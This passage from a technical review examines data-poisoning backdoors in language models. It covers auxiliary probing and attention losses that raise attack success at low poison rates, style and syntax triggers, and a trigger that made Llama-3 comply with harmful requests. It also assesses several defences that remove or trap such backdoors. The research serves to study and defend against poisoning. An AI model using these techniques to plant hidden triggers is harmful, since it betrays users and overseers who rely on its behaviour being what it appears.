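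$$\frac{\partial L_P}{\partial h} = (p - z)\,v.$$

Training moves $h$ against the gradient, so the hidden state of a triggered sentence moves along $v$ in proportion to $1-p$, and the hidden state of a clean sentence moves the opposite way in proportion to $p$. Training an ordinary linear probe uses the same loss but changes only $v$. The probing loss also trains the backbone to produce hidden states that are easier to separate.

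At the start of training, the head outputs $p$ near ½. If half the sentences contain the trigger, the average gradient for $v$ is then $\tfrac14(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{trig}})$, where $m_{\text{clean}}$ and $m_{\text{trig}}$ are the mean hidden states of the two groups. The first updates therefore turn $v$ towards $m_{\text{trig}} - m_{\text{clean}}$, the trigger direction. Updates to the backbone widen this existing difference between the groups.

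The ordinary backdoor loss allows triggered inputs to share hidden states with genuine target-class inputs, as in the two-coordinate example, but the probing loss penalises this. If half the probing set is triggered sentences and the other half is clean sentences split evenly between the two sentiments, $L_P$ can't fall below about 0.48 when hidden states are shared this way. Guessing gives 0.69, and the loss can approach zero if triggered inputs have hidden states separate from those of clean inputs.

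$L_P$ does not involve the target class, so a network trained on this loss alone would learn to recognise the trigger but would not learn to classify triggered sentences as positive. The network has to learn that connection from $L_B$, and a simple calculation suggests why the probing loss could make this easier. When the main head trains on a poisoned example with hidden state $h$, its target-class score for another triggered sentence with hidden state $h'$ rises in proportion to $h^\top h'$. If the probing loss has given both hidden states an extra component of length $a$ along $v$, this product grows by $a^2$. Each poisoned example then has more influence on how the network classifies other triggered sentences, so fewer examples might be enough. Chen and colleagues give a similar motivation in words, saying that they aim to increase the trigger information in the backbone's representation.

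### Keeping the original sentences

Chen and colleagues also tested changing only the training data, not the loss. They kept each original sentence alongside its poisoned version instead of replacing it, so the training set contained, for example, a negative review with its true label and the same review with the trigger and the label "positive".

A network can fit an isolated poisoned review by memorising something about that review. It can't fit both a poisoned review and its clean original this way, because they have nearly the same content but different labels. The trigger is the only consistent explanation for the difference. Chen and colleagues call this implicit contrastive learning. This effect doesn't apply to label-consistent attacks, where both copies have the same label.

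Keeping the originals requires control of only the dataset, while adding a probing loss requires control of the training run. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who trains a model and publishes it. Such an attacker has much less reason to keep the poison rate low, because nobody else needs to see the training data. The probing loss results at a 1% poison rate are therefore more useful for studying how backdoors form than for assessing likely attacks.

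### Attack success in three settings

The version of the paper that Chen and colleagues presented at EMNLP 2022 covers three transformers of similar design: BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The datasets are SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), a hate-speech dataset and AG's News (news items sorted into four topics). With two triggers, this gives 18 combinations of trigger, model and dataset.

One trigger is a rare sentence structure, and the other is a writing style. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced style triggers, using a paraphrasing model to rewrite sentences in the style of the Bible, for example. "It's a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth" became a sentence that begins "This is a mighty work of the lord". Such a trigger has no fixed word, so the network has to learn a more abstract feature.

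Chen and colleagues tested each combination in three settings that make attacks harder. The first limits the attacker to modifying 1% of the training sentences, and the second allows only label-consistent attacks. In the third, clean fine-tuning, the attacker poisons 20% of the data, and the victim then trains the model further on clean data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on SST-2.

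| Setting | Trigger | Model | Standard attack | Originals kept | Probing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% poison rate | Syntax | BERT | 51.59 | 60.48 | 89.90 |
| 1% poison rate | Syntax | DistilBERT | 54.77 | 57.41 | 89.68 |
| 1% poison rate | Style | BERT | 54.97 | 58.28 | 83.44 |
| 1% poison rate | Style | DistilBERT | 44.70 | 49.34 | 81.35 |
| Label-consistent | Syntax | BERT | 84.41 | 88.36 | 94.40 |
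| Label-consistent | Syntax | DistilBERT | 77.83 | 88.91 | 94.95 |
| Label-consistent | Style | BERT | 66.00 | 77.59 | 84.99 |
| Label-consistent | Style | DistilBERT | 66.45 | 76.60 | 85.21 |
| After clean fine-tuning | Syntax | BERT | 70.91 | 98.90 | 85.95 |
| After clean fine-tuning | Syntax | DistilBERT | 67.40 | 96.49 | 78.92 |
| After clean fine-tuning | Style | BERT | 77.48 | 91.94 | 82.78 |
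| After clean fine-tuning | Style | DistilBERT | 76.82 | 92.27 | 84.66 |

The probing loss raised the ASR in every row and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points compared with the standard attack. Its largest gains came at the 1% poison rate, where they averaged 29.1 percentage points over all 18 combinations. Keeping the originals added only 2.4 points on average in that setting. Some of the probing loss's smaller gains may be noise, because the SST-2 test set has only about 900 negative sentences, which gives an ASR near 50% a standard error of about 1.7 points.

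After clean fine-tuning, keeping the originals gave an average gain of 12.8 points, compared with 8.9 for the probing loss. Keeping the originals did better in all four comparisons in the table, but in only seven of the other fourteen.

Some of the style trigger's ASR may not come from a backdoor. Qi and colleagues also attacked an unpoisoned BERT by generating up to 50 paraphrases of each SST-2 sentence in different styles. For 91.47% of the sentences, at least one paraphrase changed the model's prediction. Annotators judged that only 49.5% of a sample of these successful paraphrases kept the original sentiment. A single paraphrase would succeed much less often, but still sometimes. An ASR of 45% to 55% for the standard attack may therefore overstate what the network learned from 1% poisoned data.

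### How much triggered text each network saw

The comparison at a 1% poison rate is uneven. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences, so the standard attack uses about 69 poisoned ones. THUNLP's script builds the probing set from the whole training set regardless of the poison rate, picking either the original or the triggered version of each sentence with equal probability. On SST-2 this gives about 3,460 triggered sentences, 50 times as many as in the standard attack.

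The probing set exposes the backbone to the trigger in thousands of different sentences and adds many training steps. Its only labels are "triggered" and "clean", so it doesn't teach the network the target label, but either the extra text or the extra steps could help the network generalise from the 69 poisoned examples. The jump from 51.59% to 89.90% therefore combines the effects of the new objective and of more triggered text.

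A control experiment could test whether the gain comes from the probing task or just from more exposure to the trigger. The second head would receive the same sentences but predict something unrelated to the trigger, such as whether a sentence is longer than average. If the attack success rate stayed near 52% with this task and reached 90% with the probing task, more exposure could not explain the gain. Chen and colleagues don't report such a control.

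Keeping the originals has a similar problem in the other two settings, because the network trains on more poisoned examples than in the standard attack. At a 20% poison rate, the standard attack poisons 1,384 of the SST-2 sentences. For clean fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues describe adding a poisoned copy of *every* training sentence, which gives five times as many. THUNLP's code copies only the sentences outside the target class, about half of the training set, which gives about 2.5 times as many. For label-consistent attacks, Chen and colleagues add a poisoned copy of every target-class sentence, again about 2.5 times as many.

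The number of poisoned examples stays the same only at the 1% poison rate, where the average gain was just 2.4 points. Putting the originals back may do little by itself, and much of the benefit in the other settings may come from the additional poisoned examples. It's also possible that the contrast between an original and its copy helps more with thousands of pairs than with 69. It's unclear from the published results how much each explanation contributes, because no experiment adds the extra poisoned examples without the originals.

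### Six probe readings

Chen and colleagues probed six BERT models for SST-2, one for each combination of trigger and training method, to check whether the trigger had become more readable. With the probing loss, probe accuracy rose from 89.02% to 98.02% for the syntactic trigger and from 85.07% to 94.14% for the style trigger. Keeping the originals gave a probe accuracy of 92.54% for the syntactic trigger.

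The increase shows that the loss had its intended effect, but it isn't surprising, because the network had trained on almost the same task that the probe tested. The paper also doesn't report whether the probes were scored on sentences held out from the probing loss. If some sentences were used for both, part of the increase could be memorisation.

Under the standard attack, with no added training to separate poisoned inputs from clean ones, the probe already scored 85% to 89%. If its data had the same even mix as the published probing set, it could have scored at most 75% on a network that represented triggered sentences exactly like genuine positive ones. So triggered sentences probably had a partly separate representation. Without a score for an unpoisoned BERT, though, it's unclear how much of this separation came from poisoning.

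Chen and colleagues' results at the 1% poison rate fit the idea that readability drives attack strength. For the syntactic trigger, ASR rises in the same order as probe accuracy:

| Training method (BERT, SST-2, syntax) | Probe accuracy | ASR at 1% poison rate | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 89.02% | 51.59% | 70.91% |
| Originals kept | 92.54% | 60.48% | 98.90% |
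| Probing loss | 98.02% | 89.90% | 85.95% |

Across the six models, the correlation between probe accuracy and ASR is about 0.87 at the 1% poison rate and about 0.27 after clean fine-tuning. Six models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Even if the readings were independent, a correlation of 0.27 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9. They aren't independent, because three models share one trigger and three share the other. The paper doesn't report which setting the probed models came from, so at least one of these correlations compares probe accuracy in some models with ASR in others.

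Part of the correlation may also run in the opposite direction, from attack strength to readability, because the ASR sets a lower bound on probe accuracy at the last layer. If accuracy on clean negative sentences is about 91%, the same as overall, an ASR of 51.59% guarantees that a linear probe can reach about 71% on an even mix of triggered and clean negative sentences. An ASR of 89.90% guarantees about 90%. Anything that strengthens the attack would raise this lower bound, whether or not it affected readability first.

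The last column of the table is the clearest evidence that a backdoor's durability doesn't depend only on how readable its trigger is. Keeping the originals produced a less readable trigger than the probing loss did, yet the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning much better. Before fine-tuning, the two methods had almost equal ASRs, 99.45% and 99.12%.

This result doesn't rule out readability as one cause among several, because the network with the originals had also been trained on far more poisoned examples with the target label. Those examples train the whole path from trigger to output. The probing loss trains only recognition, so fine-tuning might weaken the connection between the trigger signal and the target label while leaving the signal intact. A probe on the fine-tuned models would test this. If it still scored near 98% after the ASR had dropped to 86%, fine-tuning would have damaged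 the network's use of the signal.

A more direct test would take a network trained with the probing loss at a 1% poison rate, remove the direction $v$ from its hidden states and measure the ASR again. If the ASR fell back towards 52% while clean accuracy held, the network would have been using the signal that the probing loss strengthened. If the ASR stayed at 90%, either the gain came from something else or the network had also stored the trigger along other directions. Chen and colleagues measured readability and attack success separately and did not intervene on the hidden states.

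### Evidence from other triggers and losses

Qi and colleagues had already used the same kind of loss in their style attack. As they describe it, the second classifier predicts which examples in the poisoned training set are poisoned and uses no separate probing set, so their comparison avoids the problem of extra triggered text. With BERT on SST-2, adding this loss raised the ASR from 92.16% to 94.70%.

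That 2.5-point gain is much smaller than the 28.5 points Chen and colleagues found for the style trigger at a 1% poison rate. But the two experiments differ in more than the amount of triggered text. Qi and colleagues had tuned the poison rate to maximize the ASR, so their attack had little room to improve. Running their version of the loss at a 1% poison rate would show how much of the larger gain depends on the probing set.

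They also added the loss to attacks with simpler triggers, a rare word and a fixed sentence. The ASR was already 100% for both, so it couldn't rise. A difference appeared only when they filtered the test inputs with ONION, which deletes words that look out of place. After filtering, the extra loss raised the ASR from 30.92% to 47.69% for the sentence trigger, but the ASR for the rare word stayed at about 25%.

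Qi and colleagues suggest that the loss helps the network retain complex features it might otherwise lose. A related explanation is that ONION often deletes only part of a sentence trigger, and a network trained more heavily to recognise the trigger can still detect what remains. If ONION deletes a one-word trigger, no part of it remains for the network to detect.

Their choice of trigger style gives another comparison between readability and attack strength. For each of five styles, they trained BERT to distinguish rewritten sentences from originals, then measured the ASR of a backdoor that used the style as its trigger:

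| Trigger style | Accuracy at recognising the style | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 94.69% | 94.70% |
| Poetry | 93.09% | 91.61% |
| Shakespeare | 92.64% | 91.94% |
| Lyrics | 92.59% | 91.49% |
| Tweets | 78.43% | 72.30% |

The correlation is above 0.99, though Tweets accounts for most of it. Poetry, Shakespeare and Lyrics are too close together to rank. The recognition test also trained the whole network, so it measures how easily BERT can learn to spot a style, not whether a linear probe can find it in frozen hidden states.

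These results are good evidence that a distinctive trigger is easier to turn into a backdoor. They are weaker evidence about the probing loss, because the styles differ in the text itself. A rewritten sentence that hardly differs from an ordinary one gives the network less to learn from, which would lower both numbers. To show that internal readability matters, an experiment has to keep the trigger the same and change only how the network represents it.

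An auxiliary loss that acts on attention can also strengthen a backdoor. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, trained randomly chosen heads to concentrate on the trigger, as some heads in backdoored models already do. (In the most concentrated 1% of heads, the average weight on the trigger was 0.89 in a backdoored BERT and 0.21 in a clean one.) Their loss is

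$$L_{\text{attn}} = -\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{\tilde x \in \tilde D}\;\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(h)}_{i,t}(\tilde x).$$

Here $\tilde D$ is the set of poisoned sentences, $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $H$ is the number of chosen heads. $A^{(h)}_{i,t}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the trigger at position $t$ when it updates token $i$. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the chosen heads put all their weight on the trigger. Clean sentences do not contribute to the loss.

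Lyu and colleagues added this loss to ten existing attacks and reported a higher ASR at almost every poison rate they tried, from 1% to 30%. Several attacks came close to 100% in all settings. The loss uses only the poisoned examples already in the training set, so training a model directly on how to process the trigger can strengthen an attack without the large probing set that Chen and colleagues used.

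Lyu and colleagues' attention loss doesn't directly reward linear readability, but it may still increase it. When heads attend to the trigger from every position, they probably copy information about it throughout the residual stream, which may make it easier for a probe to find. Measuring probe accuracy with and without the loss would test this. If the loss raised the attack success rate but left probe accuracy unchanged, that would show that attacks can get stronger without making the trigger more linearly readable.

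On balance, training a network to recognise or attend to the trigger seems to help when poisoned examples are scarce. Linear readability is a plausible explanation for the benefit, but this hypothesis rests mainly on six probe readings from one model on one dataset.

### Detection and larger models

Chen and colleagues ran no detection test, so their results don't show whether the probing loss makes a backdoored model easier to catch, even though a linear probe can read the trigger with 98% accuracy. They trained their probes on sentences already labelled as triggered or clean, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels. Qi and colleagues tested ONION, but it checks the words of the input, not the hidden states.

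Even with labels, a probe's accuracy on balanced data can overstate how well it would detect triggers when they are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the trigger, and the probe makes errors at the same rate on both groups. At 98.02% accuracy, it would flag about 98 triggered inputs and 196 clean ones, so one flag in three would be correct. At 89.02%, it would flag about 89 triggered inputs and 1,087 clean ones. The probing loss would make this detector much more useful, but the defender would still have to check many false alarms.

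No one seems to have published a replication of the probing-loss experiments in 2025 or 2026, or a test of the same loss on a larger language model. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and Chen and colleagues used them only as classifiers. The nearest recent work tests ordinary poisoning. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports attack success rates of 89.45% for the trigger "James Bond" and 90.11% for "Martin King" in LLaMA 3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, at a poison rate of 3% per trigger. Training on several triggers together changed these rates by less than 1.5 percentage points.

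With triggers this simple, a probing loss could add at most about ten points to the attack success rate. Lower poison rates, or triggers based on syntax or style, would make an effect easier to see in a model of that size.

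## Other training objectives that move or remove the trigger signal

The probing loss makes a trigger easier to read from the final hidden state. Defenders can add their own training objectives to change where in the network the backdoor forms, or to stop it from forming. One defence confines the backdoor to the last few layers of an image classifier. Another adds a small side classifier at the bottom of a language model, which learns the backdoor instead of the main model. Both reduce the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to below 10% for most simple triggers. The ASR stays higher for triggers that rewrite a whole sentence, though part of it probably comes from ordinary errors.

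### Confining the backdoor to the last layers

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, divide an image classifier into a *stem*, which contains most of the layers, and a small classification head. In their CIFAR-10 network, the head consists of the last two of 13 convolutional layers and the readout. They train both on the poisoned data, along with an extra head that tries to redraw the input image from the stem's output. The loss is

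$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda_1\big(\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat x)\big).$$

$L_{\text{clf}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $\hat x$ is the redrawn image, and TV (total variation) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights are $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$.

After training, they discard the reconstruction head and freeze the stem. They then reset the classification head to random weights and train it on a small set of clean images. Retraining the head this way removes the backdoor only if the backdoor formed there. The table shows what each step contributes on CIFAR-10 for two triggers, a nearly invisible noise pattern and a watermark.

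| Reconstruction loss | New head | ASR, noise | Clean accuracy, noise | ASR, watermark | Clean accuracy, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100.00% | 89.28% | 99.61% | 89.48% |
| No | Yes | 99.99% | 85.08% | 51.87% | 84.26% |
| Yes | No | 99.96% | 89.06% | 99.81% | 88.50% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.72% | 83.72% | 12.01% | 80.01% |

Without the reconstruction loss, a head trained without the noise trigger still assigns almost every triggered image to the target class, so the stem must already place these images on the target class's side of the decision boundary. With the loss, the backdoor is just as strong at first, but it disappears when the old head is removed. Across ten attacks, the full defence lowered average ASR from 97.95% to 4.75% and clean accuracy from 88.54% to 82.93%.

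The defence also worked against an attack designed to plant the backdoor in hidden layers. When the attack targeted the input of the readout, the attack success rate after replacing the head was 93.64% without the reconstruction loss and 4.32% with it. Clean accuracy was 82.06% without the loss and 84.52% with it.

Raising the loss weight $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 10 reduced ASR for the noise trigger from 53.77% to 0.74%. Raising it to 20 left ASR at about 1% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.01% to 81.37%, probably because the stem then learned more features for drawing and fewer for classifying.

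The reconstruction loss weakens the backdoor by changing how the stem groups images. The stem still has to keep enough information to redraw the trigger, because the image $x$ in the loss includes it, so a linear probe might still detect the trigger at the stem's output. Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of cars with the noise trigger, whose target class was "airplane". The triggered cars lay among the airplanes after ordinary training, but among the clean cars after training with the reconstruction loss. The plot has only two dimensions, so a separate trigger direction could easily exist without being visible in it. If one exists, the new head's training doesn't reward using it, because the training images never contain the trigger.

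The size of the head limits how far the reconstruction loss can move the backdoor. When the head was only the readout, ASR stayed above 96% for all four triggers tested, even with the reconstruction loss. When the head had two more convolutional layers than usual, ASR was about as low as with the usual head, but clean accuracy fell to between 73% and 78% because there were too few clean images to train so many layers. The defence also lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six percentage points when the training data contain no poison.

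### Trapping the backdoor near the input

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) do nearly the opposite for language models. They attach a small classifier, the *honeypot*, to an early layer to learn the backdoor, then remove the honeypot after training.

They chose an early layer because of an experiment on RoBERTa, in which they froze the model and trained small classifiers on the hidden states of different layers. The training data was SST-2 film reviews, 5% of them poisoned with either the meaningless word "bb" or a Bible-like style. Classifiers on layers 0 to 4 quickly fitted the poisoned examples but did poorly on the clean ones. Early layers represent words and phrases well, which is enough to spot a trigger, but judging sentiment requires features that develop in later layers.

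These classifiers contained a whole transformer layer and predicted the training label, so they don't show that the trigger is linearly decodable. The experiment also probably reveals little about poisoning, because the frozen layers couldn't adapt to the trigger. It does show that a classifier restricted to early features learns the backdoor much more easily than the main task.

The honeypot is the same kind of small classifier, attached to layer 1. Let $p_y$ be the probability it gives to an example's training label. Its loss is a generalised cross-entropy,

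$$L_H = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla L_H = p_y^{\,q}\,\nabla L_{\text{CE}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy and $q = 0.5$. The second formula shows the effect. An example with $p_y = 0.25$ contributes half its usual gradient, while one with $p_y = 0.95$ contributes nearly all of it. The honeypot therefore concentrates on examples it already finds easy, most of which are poisoned.

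The main classifier trains on an example only if the honeypot finds it hard enough:

$$L_T = \mathbf{1}\big[W(x) > c\big]\;L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_T(x),y\big), \qquad W(x) = \frac{L_{\text{CE}}(f_H(x),y)}{\bar L_{\text{CE}}(f_T)}.$$

Here $f_H$ is the honeypot, $f_T$ is the main classifier, the bar marks an average over the last 100 training steps, and $c = 0.1$. Suppose the main classifier's average loss is 0.6. A poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has $W = 0.03$, so the main classifier does not train on it. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.5 has $W = 0.83$ and counts fully in training.

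With this hard cut-off, the honeypot filters out the training examples that would teach the main network to connect the trigger to the target label. It doesn't remove the trigger from the main network's hidden states. On SST-2 with RoBERTa, this lowered the ASR of the word trigger from 100% to 6.56% and clean accuracy from 94.61% to 93.71%.

The filter has to be ready before the main classifier starts to learn. With 200 or fewer warm-up steps for the honeypot, ASR on SST-2 stayed at 100%, but with 400 it was 8.64%. A threshold of $c = 0.05$ let through enough poisoned examples to give an ASR of about 35%, while at $c = 0.4$ the filter also excluded useful clean examples, and clean accuracy dropped to 83.54%.

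As expected from the experiment on frozen layers, the honeypot worked better at earlier layers. Placing it at any layer from 0 to 3 kept the word trigger's ASR below 10%, but ASR was noticeably higher when it was at layers 4 to 6, where clean examples also become easier to classify.

This defence works better when the trigger is easy to detect, because the honeypot can only filter out the poisoned examples it detects. Tang and colleagues tested three ways to make detection harder: using few poisoned examples, giving half of the triggered examples their correct labels, and showing only parts of the trigger in training. Combining all three raised ASR to 24.90%, compared with 91.22% without the defence.

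### Whether the network learns the task or the trigger first

A ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 learned a patch trigger long before it mastered the main task. Pre-trained language models seem to learn the main task first. *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues) found that RoBERTa's clean accuracy rose well before its ASR. Partway through training, triggered negative reviews still had nearly the same hidden states as ordinary negative ones. Later, the hidden states of the triggered reviews formed four clusters, one for each trigger word.

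Pre-training plausibly explains the difference. RoBERTa's upper layers already contain features that help with sentiment, so the main task needs little new learning, while the link between "bb" and a label is arbitrary. When the learning rate was low, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet also learned the main task before it learned a patch trigger. The honeypot fits this pattern because it takes its input from layer 1, where features for sentiment are still poor.

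The order matters for anti-backdoor learning, a defence for image classifiers that treats the examples a network learns fastest as poisoned. When Tang and colleagues applied it to language models, fewer than 20% of the examples it isolated were poisoned, and ASR stayed between 67% and 91%.

Zhu and colleagues instead stop the model from getting as far as the trigger. They keep the ordinary loss and restrict how much the model can change, by using fewer epochs, a lower learning rate or a smaller capacity. To reduce capacity, they freeze RoBERTa and add small trainable modules throughout it, such as LoRA matrices. A tiny network generates all the new weights from one shared vector:

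$$V_{\text{all}} = P_2\big(\sigma(P_1(E))\big).$$

$E$ is a learned vector, $P_1$ compresses it to a few numbers (the bottleneck), $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $P_2$ expands the result into all the added weights. On SST-2 with a word trigger, reducing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 lowered ASR from 97.15% to 8.11% and clean accuracy from 94.51% to 93.68%.

Tang and colleagues later compared this approach with the honeypot on RoBERTa and SST-2. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy:

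| Trigger | No defence | Honeypot | Restricted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.00% / 94.61% | 6.56% / 93.71% | 16.35% / 92.54% |
| Sentence | 100.00% / 94.38% | 7.71% / 92.39% | 52.15% / 92.31% |
| Style | 100.00% / 93.92% | 20.87% / 93.15% | 60.52% / 92.23% |
| Syntax | 100.00% / 94.49% | 22.90% / 93.34% | 59.11% / 92.92% |

Zhu and colleagues report lower ASRs for their own method, about 42% for each of the last three triggers, but they used different restrictions to get them. They used a bottleneck of a single number for the sentence and syntactic triggers, and a very low learning rate for the style trigger. A defender who can't measure ASR has no direct way to choose the best restriction for an unknown trigger, and clean accuracy is a poor guide because it changes so little.

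Restricted training can also suppress rare patterns that the model should learn, because a small group of legitimate examples looks much like a small group of poisoned ones during training. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items that the model had to sort by topic. Reducing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.56% to 92.20% on reviews and from 95.42% to 71.21% on news.

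### Planting known triggers to find unknown ones

These three defences act during training on the poisoned data, so they can't help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case with a method called Locphylax. The defender has the model and some clean examples but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's output.

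The defender first plants two new backdoors. Two known phrases, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", make the model answer "What can I say". The loss adds a clustering term to the ordinary training loss $L_{\text{inj}}$ on clean inputs and both kinds of triggered input:

$$L = L_{\text{inj}} + \alpha L_{\text{cluster}}, \qquad L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert^2 + \lVert h_i-\mu_{k'}\rVert^2\Big).$$

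Here $I_k$ is the set of inputs with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is an input's hidden state at the last layer, $\mu_k$ is the mean hidden state for trigger $k$, and $\mu_{k'}$ is the mean for the other trigger. The factor $\alpha$ is a power of ten that brings the two losses to a similar size. If $s_k$ is the average squared distance of the hidden states in group $k$ from their mean, the clustering term equals $2(s_1+s_2) + 2\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2$. Minimizing this term tightens each group and moves the two groups together.

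This loss doesn't include the attacker's trigger, but Lin and colleagues found that inputs with this unknown trigger still clustered near those with the known triggers at the last layer, although the groups took different, irregular paths through the middle layers. The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer correctly on clean inputs and on inputs with the known triggers, which also largely removes the unknown backdoor.

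The gathering at the last layer is probably more a result of the new behaviour than its cause. After the first stage, the unknown trigger also makes the model output "What can I say". Inputs that lead to the same first word should have similar hidden states at the last layer. Lin and colleagues give much the same explanation. It is harder to explain why the attacker's trigger starts to produce the defender's sentence at all.

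They made single attention heads attend equally to all earlier tokens and measured how much this weakened the unknown trigger. In one model, doing this to heads in layers 5 and 11 cut the trigger's ASR by 97% before the new backdoors were present, but only by about 20% afterwards, when the most important heads were in layers 4, 6 and 7. The model seems to have started processing the old trigger through the new backdoors' pathway, perhaps because it learned a general response to odd inserted phrases.

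The main tests used SST-2 with a backdoor that adds "Aha" to the answer, and three kinds of trigger: a word, a phrase and a long passage. Average results for each model were:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60% | 5.88% | 93.45% | 94.59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.98% | 2.92% | 95.10% | 95.43% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.33% | 4.42% | 94.27% | 94.38% |

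The average attack success rate (ASR) afterwards was 4.41%. Clean accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point in the nine cases, and in one it rose by 2.8 points. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left ASR at about 90% in Llama-3 and Qwen, so planting the extra backdoors helps.

However, ASR measures only how often the model outputs "Aha", so it would also fall if the unknown trigger still produced the defender's sentence. Lin and colleagues show examples of triggered prompts that get correct answers again, but accuracy on all triggered prompts would test the repair better.

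Locphylax was less effective against a syntactic trigger that made Llama-3 comply with harmful requests. After the defense, the attack success rate was still 23.07%. The planted triggers are inserted phrases, and what the model learns from them may not extend to an unusual sentence structure. Lin and colleagues tested only text models.

### Pulling triggered and clean hidden states together

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, come closest to reversing the probing loss. They take clean inputs $x$, add an estimate of the trigger to get $x^t$, and fine-tune the backdoored model to treat the two alike:

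$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x,y) + \lambda_{\text{pred}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p^t)+\mathrm{KL}(p^t\,\Vert\,p)\big] + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\big[1-\cos(h,h^t)\big] + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $p$ and $p^t$ are the model's output probabilities for the two inputs, $h$ and $h^t$ are the hidden states just before the classification head, and $\theta_0$ is the backdoored model's weights. KL measures how much $p$ and $p^t$ differ. The three $\lambda$ values are 1.0, 0.1 and 0.05.

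The method addresses a weakness of *gradient ascent*, which removes a backdoor by raising the loss on poisoned examples. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a class's score is $p_k - 1$ for the attacker's label and $p_k$ for every other class. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the scores of all other classes, whether or not they are correct. The trigger may then push inputs towards a different wrong class, which ASR doesn't detect. Requiring $p^t$ to match $p$ avoids this because it penalises any change the trigger causes.

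The cosine term acts directly on the trigger signal. In the two-coordinate example, a clean source-class input is at $(-2,0)$ and its triggered version is at $(2,3)$, so the term is 1.55. The term falls to zero once the two vectors point the same way, even if their lengths differ. Moving the triggered version to $(-6,0)$ would therefore give zero, but a linear probe might still tell clean and triggered inputs apart. The published evaluation doesn't test this because it measures labels rather than probe accuracy.

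The cosine term also seems to matter less than the others, since removing it usually raised ASR only slightly. Removing the penalty on weight changes raised ASR for a word trigger in a Qwen news classifier from 9.33% to 40.93%. It's surprising that this penalty helps so much, since it keeps the weights close to their backdoored values. Chapagain and colleagues suggest that it stabilises training.

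They report a label flip rate, which matches the definition of ASR used here. They also measure accuracy on triggered inputs and compare it with the accuracy of a model retrained on clean data. HSOL in the table is a hate-speech dataset.

| Model, dataset and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered accuracy after | Triggered accuracy, retrained model |
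|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, SST-2, word | 91.34% | 9.87% | 95.66% | 94.01% | 93.25% | 96.12% |
| LLaMA-2, SST-2, phrase | 99.12% | 8.99% | 96.16% | 94.18% | 91.98% | 93.94% |
| LLaMA-2, SST-2, syntax | 93.09% | 19.96% | 95.17% | 94.18% | 79.35% | 78.99% |
| BERT, HSOL, syntax | 99.68% | 47.55% | 94.93% | 95.09% | 74.65% | 74.77% |

The repaired BERT still has an ASR of 47.55%, but it is as accurate on triggered inputs as a model that never had the backdoor. Rewriting the sentences probably removes or obscures much of the evidence for the correct label. The repair failed more clearly on Mistral's news classifier, where the ASR with a syntactic trigger was still 69.07% and triggered accuracy was 46.80%, compared with 78.50% for the retrained model.

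The defender first has to find the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues use CUBE to find small, compact clusters in the hidden states of the training data, then estimate the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in those clusters. The repair therefore depends on the trigger initially having a distinct signal in the hidden states. They don't report how often CUBE identifies poisoned examples correctly, so it's unclear whether the Mistral failure comes from a poor estimate of the trigger or from the loss. Removing a known trigger direction from the weights has a similar requirement but needs no further training.

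### What each defence needs

| Defence | What the defender must have | What it assumes about the trigger | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap and Replace | Poisoned training data and some clean images | A small head can absorb the backdoor | Output of the stem, three layers before the end |
| Honeypot | Poisoned training data | Early layers can recognise it more easily than the task | Layer 1, by filtering examples for the whole model |
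| Restricted training | Poisoned training data | The model learns it after the task | All trainable weights |
| Locphylax | The backdoored model and clean examples | It responds like the planted phrases | Last layer, though the whole pathway changes |
| Trigger-invariant unlearning | The backdoored model, poisoned data and clean examples | The defender can estimate it | Last hidden state and output |

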